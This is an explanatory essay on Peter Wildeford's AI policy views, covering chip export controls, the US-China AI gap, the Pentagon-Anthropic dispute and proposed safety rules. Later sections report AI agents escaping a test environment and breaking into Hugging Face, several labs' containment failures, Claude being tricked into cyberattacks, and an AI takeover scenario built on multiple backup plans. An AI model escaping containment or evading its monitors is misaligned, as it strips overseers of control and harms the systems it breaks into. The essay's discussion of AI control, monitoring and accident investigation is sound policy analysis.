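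The government formalized the decision on January 13, 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that the rule also covered comparable chips from other companies, and criticizes Washington for never settling what the controls should achieve or how to measure their success. US officials now review applications case by case and limit the volume. China approved some imports but attached its own conditions to protect its push for self-reliance. The limits on both sides make Wildeford's worst case less likely, because it depended on large quantities of chips.

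Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* ties the case for chip export controls to AI timelines. A head start of a year or two could be decisive if superintelligence arrives during it. If superintelligence is decades away, China has time to develop its own chips, and the US gives up sales for a temporary advantage. Wildeford falls between these cases, since his August 2025 median for AGI was 2033, several years after Chinese chips were due to match the H200. His case for controls therefore can't rest on the H200 alone and depends on the US staying ahead with each new generation of chips. This is plausible if SMIC's progress remains stalled, but it requires the US lead to last longer than people who expected AGI in 2027 needed it to.

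### Smuggling and rented chips

On the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department unsealed a guilty plea in Operation Gatekeeper, a case against businessmen who had tried to smuggle H200s and similar chips to China. Prosecutors called the chips among the most advanced ever developed and said exporting them to China was strictly prohibited. "Wow - this DOJ really gets it," Wildeford wrote. "Trump should listen."

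Smuggling matters to his argument because a lead in compute shrinks with every chip smuggled into China. David Feith of the Hudson Institute told Congress in 2026 that smuggling and loopholes appeared to have let vast quantities of advanced American technology reach China. The Institute for Progress had recommended in *The H20 Problem* that the government track chips after export. In The Power Law, Grunewald proposed paying whistleblowers as another response to smuggling.

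Until November 2026, Chinese developers could legally rent American chips in overseas data centers, for example in Malaysia, which was often simpler than smuggling them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes how this changed after a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials were investigating for supplying Chinese customers with American compute. The Commerce Department had reportedly paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the responsible bureau. In November, the department issued a rule that closed the rental loophole, required licenses for five more countries where diversion was likely, and made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. It also blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies.

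Rhodium then compared the compute installed in the US with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. It estimated how the ratio would change under two policies. In the first, the US lets Chinese firms rent chips through American cloud companies. In the second, it enforces the rental rule, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses.

| | Peak or level in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
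|---|---|---|---|
| Looser policy | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict policy | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

These estimates allow a rough test of the claim that controls backfire. If the critics are entirely right, China's chip production would grow slowly under the looser policy and quickly under the strict one. Even then, the American lead in 2030 would be five to one under either policy, and the strict policy would have given the US a larger lead in 2027. If controls speed up Chinese production less than the critics claim, the strict policy would give the US a larger lead in 2030 as well. This supports Wildeford's side, though the result could reverse after 2030, when a larger Chinese chip industry would still be growing. Rhodium expects the US to settle on a muddled policy between the two.

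### How far behind China is

In November 2025 Wildeford estimated that China was about eight months behind the US in AI. By late 2026 the gap looked smaller on at least one measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight (downloadable) model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

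Neither number is a direct test of Wildeford's estimate, because both compare open-weight models with closed ones, while he was comparing two countries. Raschka's calculation also leaves out unreleased models, and the leading American companies hold back some of their strongest, so the gap between the countries could be well over three months. The cybersecurity estimate is close to Wildeford's eight months, and general benchmarks may overstate the ability of models whose developers concentrate on doing well on them.

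Each month of lead also meant a larger gap in ability in 2026, because AI was improving faster. If the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, doubles every four months, a country with an eight-month lead has AI that can complete tasks four times as long. At the early 2026 pace of one doubling every two months or slightly more, a three-month lead still means tasks about two and a half times as long, so the gap in ability may have narrowed much less than the gap in time.

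Both sides of the argument about controls can cite the narrowing as evidence. Critics can point out that Chinese developers nearly caught up despite years of restrictions. Wildeford could reply that the US licensed H200s and left the rental loophole open for most of 2026, which is roughly what he had warned against. Better evidence should come in 2027 if the government enforces the November rule.

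### Competing with China and keeping AI safe

The US could try to stay ahead by taking over the development of advanced AI, as it did with the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project. Wildeford argued against this in the post *Should the US do a Manhattan Project for AGI?*, which put the chance of such a project at 34%.

The figure matches the result of a workshop described in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, which Anderson-Samways and Delaney wrote for IAPS. Six professional forecasters and five policy experts looked at who had developed earlier inventions such as the computer, made individual estimates, discussed them and then revised them. Wildeford has said he uses a similar process for high-stakes forecasts. The forecasters averaged 28% and the experts 40%. In his spring 2025 interview, Wildeford said that experts are usually better at analyzing a problem and forecasters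 at turning the analysis into a number, which is a reason to lean toward the forecasters' lower figure.

The 34% is the chance that a government-led project would be first to reach a specified level of advanced AI, assuming that someone in the US gets there first, by 2035. If that assumption had a 60% chance of being true, for example, the chance of both would be about 20%. Most of the 34% came from arrangements in which companies would still do much of the work, such as a government-led consortium (14%) or a single private contractor (9%), while a government lab accounted for only 4%. Participants were far from sure, giving an average 90% range of 11% to 61%.

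Wildeford has also argued that safety rules would not make the US lose the AI race to China. In the spring 2025 interview, he compared AI to fire, which is useful but can burn buildings down. Governments have fire departments, but also building codes that make fires less likely. He said such codes don't harm innovation or mean that China will outcompete the US at building apartments.

The comparison is persuasive for rules that burden companies little, such as having outsiders test a model before release, but less so for rules that would make companies wait. An AI company that pauses for six months may lose its lead to foreign rivals, whereas a city loses nothing to them when an inspection delays an apartment block. Anthropic and many China hawks have a different answer. As Rhodium summarizes it, the US can risk slowing its own AI development only if China slows down too, and export controls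 are a way to slow China down. On this view, part of the lead's value is that it gives the US time to work on safety, so the US could pause for six months if it led by eight months but not if it led by three.

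## The dangers he sees and the rules he wants

Wildeford works on AI policy because he thinks highly capable AI could do enormous harm, including by escaping human control. He also calls himself "very optimistic" about AI and the future people could create with it. He explained how he holds both views in a September 2025 review of a book whose title predicts human extinction.

### His review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

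Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. They argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would pursue some goal that nobody intended. It could kill people without hating them, because it would use the Earth's resources for something else, much as people destroy plenty of things they have nothing against. They conclude that nobody should build such an AI for now, because once it existed it would be too late to fix the mistake.

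Wildeford reviewed the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *If We Build AI Superintelligence, Do We All Die?* According to Zvi's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Wildeford found the central claims overconfident and warned about the costs of shutting down AI development. But he also called the book "a much-needed missing piece" and wrote that "if you're not at least a little 'doomer' about this, you're not getting it."

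Yudkowsky and Soares say they are not certain that AI would cause human extinction. On a page of their book's website, "So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?", they compare the book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might still save the friend. But they consider extinction overwhelmingly more likely than survival if people rush to build superhuman AI, so they and Wildeford still disagree about the odds.

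Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes the AI industry, complained in his own review that the book's story of an AI takeover strings together many improbable steps, which is an argument for lower odds. Wildeford had made a similar point about the detailed story in AI 2027. Zvi replied that the AI in the book tries many approaches and keeps backups, so it isn't relying on a single chain of events. If an AI has five separate plans that each have a 20% chance of working, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The ending can therefore be quite likely even when a particular story leading to it is very unlikely. The 67% is too high if the plans share a weakness, since good monitoring, for example, might stop all five.

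Another reviewer in Zvi's roundup, a blogger called Nostream, put the risk lower, at 10% to 20%, but still considered it unacceptable. In a spring 2025 interview on the Center for AI Policy Podcast, Wildeford said that governments should prepare even for risks of 5% or 1%, just as people wear seat belts although they don't expect to crash.

### Why he worries more about the companies' confidence

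The day after his review came out, Wildeford wrote on Bluesky that the overconfidence "that matters most is the overconfidence of the AI companies." If Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong and governments follow their advice, people will wait longer for new medicines and other benefits of AI, but if the companies are wrong about being able to control superintelligence, there may be no second attempt.

In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that "obviously" no one should deploy superintelligence without being able to align and control it. Wildeford welcomed the statement but was concerned about the company's record of following through on what it calls obvious, and said "accountability will be key." Earlier that month, he had responded to statements from OpenAI and Anthropic about automating science within three years. He thought that timeline was too aggressive and gave his own 90% range as 4 to 20 years,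 but he still wanted people to take the statements seriously in case the companies were right.

Wildeford also doubted that a company could slow down by itself. On LessWrong, he responded to a proposal that relied on the leading AI company using up much of its lead to deal with misaligned AI, objecting that the leading company had roughly no lead. A company that is level with its rivals falls behind as soon as it pauses. If he is right, even a sincere voluntary commitment is fragile, and a rule that binds every company at once would be more reliable.

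Wildeford thinks the danger is real and the companies are too sure they can manage it. Some critics distrust the companies for nearly the opposite reason. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, calls the apocalyptic talk of chief executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei a "misdirection play" and thinks it distracts the public. He complains that they describe an existential threat as though they were passive witnesses and preventing it were someone else's job.

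### From chatbots to cyberattacks

Extinction is only one of Wildeford's concerns. In the spring 2025 interview he described about seven kinds of risk. Criminals or terrorists could use AI to attack critical infrastructure or create new diseases. AI systems could escape their operators' control, or a hostile country could steal or sabotage them. Countries might fight wars over AI, and a few people might use it to gain too much power. He also expected large effects on jobs and dangers that nobody had anticipated.

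Wildeford didn't think AI agents were dangerous yet. He said he hadn't managed to get one to book him a hotel room, "let alone take over the world." By that November, he was sharing Anthropic's report that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked Claude into carrying out real cyberattacks. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work on its own, with people stepping in at only four to six important decisions. In spring 2026, he went on the Future of Life Institute's podcast to discuss the security implications of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking skills.

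His early requests to the government were modest. IAPS had proposed a council of experts that could quickly assess a sudden AI threat, and Wildeford compared it to a fire truck. He also wanted much more technical expertise throughout the government. When the interviewer asked what he would do with a government team of 50 to 500 people thinking carefully about AI, he said having such a team was "already kind of the victory that I've wanted to achieve."

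He also agreed with part of the Trump administration's approach. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, emphasized letting private companies lead, which Wildeford later called "the right posture for a country in a technology race with China." He used that point against the administration in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

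As far as the public knew, Anthropic's Claude was then the only frontier AI system on the Pentagon's classified networks. When Anthropic negotiated its $200 million contract, it barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons without human oversight. The Pentagon agreed, but later demanded to use Claude for "all lawful purposes." Secretary of War Pete Hegseth summoned Amodei and gave him a deadline that week to accept, but Anthropic refused.

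Hegseth had threatened to end the contract and also to take one of two steps that Wildeford considered far more serious. One was to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk," which would ban it from doing business with other Pentagon contractors. The government normally uses this label for Chinese equipment such as Huawei's and had not even applied it to DeepSeek. The other was to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for national security emergencies, to compel Anthropic to cooperate. Wildeford pointed out that these two threats contradict each other, because Anthropic can't be both a danger to national defense and indispensable to it.

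In *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, Wildeford nevertheless called the Pentagon's principle "entirely defensible." Raytheon doesn't choose the targets for its missiles, and if every contractor could veto particular uses, company boards would shape military doctrine. The Pentagon also had reason to worry about relying on Silicon Valley. In 2018 Google withdrew from Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, after thousands of employees protested. Analysts lost tools they had been promised, and some programs had to start again.

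Wildeford thought the comparison with Google failed because Anthropic wasn't withdrawing from military work. The military already used Claude for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. Anthropic had stated its two limits in advance and had never objected to a particular operation. He argued that the normal remedy when a customer's requirements change is to end the contract. Other AI companies would learn from threats that the Pentagon might punish them over terms it had already accepted, and their safest response would be to stay off classified networks. OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to "all lawful purposes," but none of them was working on those networks under real operational pressure.

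His argument is stronger for Anthropic's limit on weapons than for its limit on surveillance. The limit on weapons is partly a technical warning. Engineers test Boeing's flight control software against known failures and certify it to specific tolerances, but nobody can yet do this for a language model. A manufacturer that says its product isn't reliable enough for a task is not dictating military doctrine. Surveillance is different, because Claude may be quite good at it. Anthropic was concerned that AI can combine scattered, harmless facts into a detailed picture of someone's life, for millions of people at once, and that the law hasn't caught up. That is a judgment about what the government should be allowed to do, and the Pentagon says companies shouldn't make that decision.

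Wildeford argued that Congress should decide. He asked it to set reliability standards for military AI, require incident reports, oversee autonomous weapons and limit AI surveillance by law. He also wanted it to fund "military-grade AI" that follows a commander's intent and resists sabotage. This would respect the Pentagon's principle while giving Anthropic much of what it wanted. But legislation would take time. Ending the contract would meanwhile leave the military without its only frontier model on classified networks, much as Google's withdrawal had left analysts without tools. One reader commented that Congress had never passed a binding law on military AI, and blamed the industry's political spending and lobbying.

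### An accident investigator for AI

Since moving to AIPN, Wildeford has proposed giving the government more power over AI companies. His job is to work out what the group should ask for. His colleague Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI policy director, handles its dealings with Congress and the executive branch, according to FAS, a science policy organization. In his mentor profile for MATS, Wildeford suggests several projects for research fellows, based on early ideas rather than draft laws. He wants to have them ready for "future policy windows."

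One of them starts with the President summoning AI company chiefs and security advisers because he has become extremely concerned about superintelligence. The fellow has to write a memo telling the President what to do. It should answer questions such as how far ahead China really is and what the US could verify in 30 days, and state how confident the fellow is in each answer. Trump met top AI executives at the White House on September 29, 2026, which makes the scenario more plausible.

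Another project would design an AI equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes. After a crash, the law requires the wreckage to be preserved, and investigators can subpoena evidence. But when an AI goes rogue, Wildeford writes, the investigation "runs at the pleasure of the company being investigated." The evidence would include records of what the model did and the exact version of the model that did it, and the company could delete or withhold either.

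This problem became much more concrete in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later published an account, along with partial analysis by two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research. Since outsiders can examine such an incident when the company cooperates, an investigator with legal powers would matter most when a company doesn't.

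An AI investigator would also have to decide what counts as an accident. Plane crashes are rare and hard to miss. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) cites a report that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments had gone wrong. No board could examine them all, so it would need a threshold for serious cases, and companies would have to be required to report those.

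### Protecting and containing models

Wildeford also wants a government strategy for protecting model weights, the trained parameters that make up an AI model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without paying to train it, which would undo some of the advantage that chip controls are supposed to give the US. He cites the research organization RAND as documenting that no frontier AI company is secure against the most capable state attackers. Better security would matter most for the stronger models that companies keep to themselves. It would do nothing about open-weight models, the best of which were only a few months behind by late 2026.

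His remaining project concerns AI control, a set of methods for limiting the damage a model can do even if it has bad goals. Developers monitor what the model does, keep logs it can't alter, and test whether it can escape its containment. Wildeford wants to turn these methods into "something the government could require."

MacCarthy and Beier give a good reason for such requirements. The models involved in the summer's attacks had not been released, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. Control standards could apply while a company was still developing and testing its models.

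It is less clear that anyone knows what the standards should be. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute among the organizations that disclosed serious containment failures that summer. The last is a government body that specializes in testing dangerous AI. If its experts couldn't reliably contain an agent, companies might struggle to meet a legal requirement to do so, or the requirement might become a checklist they can complete without being safe. Requiring good logs seems easier and would also help an accident investigator.

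### Objections to the rules

The best-known political objection is that safety rules help big AI companies by burdening their smaller competitors. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation to its own advantage. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas.

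In March 2026 Sacks complained more specifically that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime," according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative media group's site. Under such a regime, companies would need Washington's approval to release new models or sell AI chips abroad. Wildeford supports requiring this approval for chip sales to China. None of his project ideas would require it for releasing a model, although strict control standards could have a similar effect if a company had to meet them before it could continue.

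The charge of regulatory capture fits some of his proposals better than others. An accident investigator would mostly burden companies that have serious accidents. Protection against the best state hackers is expensive, so requiring it of every developer could favor the largest ones. Congress could reduce this problem by limiting the requirement to the most capable models, since few small companies can afford to train them.

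Capture can also leave rules too weak. Wei, Ezell and colleagues warn in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* that AI developers' influence could undermine goals such as safety and transparency. R Street, a free-market think tank, sees capture as a major risk of any AI regulation, but leaving AI companies to investigate themselves also gives them a great deal of control.

*America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) reported in January that Sacks also fears too much pessimism about AI could make the US lose to China. Wildeford can't simply dismiss this, because he also thinks the US is in a race. His proposals on logs, security and investigations would probably slow companies much less than a pause would, but if a containment test failed and a company had to stop, the delay could be long.

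New federal rules also face a dispute over whether they should override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. Trump called for a single federal standard in November 2025 and issued an executive order the next month. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens," according to Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*. A Republican and a Democrat released a draft national framework in June. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that overriding state laws would require support from both parties. AIPN's bipartisan approach therefore makes sense, but a safety rule could become one side's concession in a bargain over state laws.

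Yudkowsky and Soares would object that Wildeford's proposals are too weak. As Zvi explains their view, measures that are already politically acceptable would do very little to prevent disaster, so it is better to ask for what would work, even if it sounds extreme. Zvi himself thinks smaller measures can help. Wildeford's proposals, including an accident investigator, make most sense if AI causes serious but survivable accidents first, as it did at Hugging Face, and governments act on what they learn.
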